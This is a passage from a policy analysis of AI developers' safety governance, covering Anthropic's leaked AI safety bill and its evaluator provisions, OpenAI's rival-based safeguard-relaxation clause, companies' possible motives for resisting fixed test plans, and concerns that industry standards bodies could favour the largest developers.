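*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a narrow power to stop a release. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the government.

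Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. This fear is reasonable even with fixed fees, because a developer could hire someone else the following year. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the industry's planned body certified auditors and this bill became law, the industry would largely control who was qualified to check it. There is no evidence that Anthropic designed the two plans to work together.

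Anthropic replied that the draft did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who described the draft as a translation of the June ideas for a few congressional offices. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state laws. The courts' role has a respectable purpose, since the June proposal had asked for safeguards against government misuse of the blocking power. Hashim thinks Anthropic was trying to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it, and also praises the draft's rules on company security.

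This explanation is less convincing for the evaluators' standards, because a company that fears arbitrary decisions by officials could ask for published licensing rules and a right of appeal instead of evaluators who certify themselves.

Anthropic's public position soon changed again. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators with employee-like access. The leaked draft is evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to circulate in the autumn, but not of its final position.

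### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. The clause is the most explicit statement of competitive pressure in a developer's safety policy. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it soon afterwards.

The clause is based on marginal risk. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model may prevent few attacks. But a second poorly protected model could still add to the danger, because the rival might fix or withdraw its model, and some attackers might have access only to OpenAI's.

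OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival, but that condition alone would let it weaken its safeguards considerably. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 80%, OpenAI could drop to 81% and still meet the condition, even though the share of dangerous requests getting through would rise from 1% to 19%. Preventing this would depend on OpenAI's separate promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had kept that promise.

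The clause covers safeguards and does not let OpenAI skip tests or reports. It also gives OpenAI a reason to want detailed reports from its rivals. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released such a system, and must share information to support its claim that its own safeguards are better. It could hardly do either unless the rival reported what it had tested and how.

The same policy allows OpenAI to redact or summarise its published results where necessary, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The sentence does not require the company to mark what it has removed or explain why. California's rule on redactions, which OpenAI must now also follow, is much stricter.

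### Reasons that developers seldom give

Developers may have other reasons to dislike fixed plans and standard reports. The table separates known facts from the step an observer has to infer.

| Possible motive | Known fact | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding comparison with rivals | Google reportedly delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because of weak results on some coding benchmarks | Companies also omit safety details to avoid comparison |
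| Avoiding legal trouble | Anthropic raised the subject of developers' liability with the US government in 2023 | Fear of lawsuits makes companies avoid precise test plans |
| Keeping control of release dates | Anthropic's draft bill would make the government go to court to stop a release | Companies resist fixed plans for the same reason |

Developers' reasons for avoiding comparison differ between safety tests and coding tests, because a high score on a bioweapons test suggests that a model is dangerous. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One spends 300 hours on elicitation and reports a score of 62%, while the other spends 20 hours and reports 50%. A reader who saw only the scores would think the more careful company had the more dangerous model. That company has good reason to fear comparison, but it would benefit from a standard that made both companies report their elicitation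 hours.

A published plan can expose even an honest company to legal risk that a company without a plan avoids. If a plan fixes 20 settings for each of ten tests, and staff have a 1% chance of getting each setting wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one departure from the plan is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A law could remove most of this disadvantage by treating small, openly recorded departures leniently and punishing only those the company concealed or made to change the result.

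Vague wording can also protect a company, because it makes a broken promise harder to prove. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's 2025 standard for safeguards as "super vague", because readers cannot tell how much assurance would be enough. Vague wording is also useful when the science is changing, and the text alone does not show which purpose mattered more. Anthropic's statements on liability are also mixed. In 2023 it opposed making developers solely liable for every harm, but suggested that penalties for failing to test or disclose properly might create good incentives.

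Control over dates is probably the best supported of the three motives. Developers readily accept delays they choose themselves. Examples include OpenAI's pause in training, the Gemini delay that Kahn reports from Bloomberg, and a training delay at Anthropic, described by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Under a fixed plan, a particular score could force a delay at an inconvenient time. Still, both Hassabis's proposal and Anthropic's June proposal would eventually let someone else stop a launch, so neither company has consistently defended complete control.

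### Do standards protect the largest companies?

Some critics suspect the opposite, that large developers want standards because smaller rivals will struggle to meet them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepted the need for guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with these companies, so he has an interest too.

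Three competitors that plan to write the tests for their whole industry could choose tests that suit their own models, set fees that a start-up cannot pay, or agree on when to release products. Anthropic recognised part of this problem in 2023, when it asked regulators to explain how companies could cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were already talking before Amodei publicly called for cooperation in September.

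The proposals give smaller companies some protection. Anthropic would exempt companies below the revenue and spending limits in its proposal. Hassabis would exempt any model that is not at the frontier, which would cover most start-ups and universities. But his exemption depends on a model's abilities, so a company with $10 million in revenue and a frontier model would face the same review as Google, and would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor. The safety reason for this is that a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

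Companies may also gain from talking publicly about safety. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators thought Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules while preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Anthropic responded that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which its 2023 comment confirms. OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

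Large companies could be resisting some standards to avoid scrutiny and supporting others to hurt rivals. A selfish large company would favour expensive common tests that it helped to write, since these would cost a smaller rival a larger share of its revenue. It would resist detailed public reports, which would let critics examine its work and smaller companies reuse it. It would also resist giving outsiders the power to stop a release.

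The proposals fit this pattern only partly. Hassabis proposes common tests and would only encourage reporting, as a selfish company might, but he would eventually make passing the tests compulsory. Anthropic's June proposal fits poorly because it would require public risk reports and give the government power over releases. The leaked bill's provisions on blocking releases and on standards for evaluators fit better.

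The planned standards body could answer much of Gomez's complaint through its own rules. It could charge members in proportion to revenue and give smaller developers seats on the committees that choose the tests. It could also publish the design of each test and the reasons for any change, while keeping the current questions secret.
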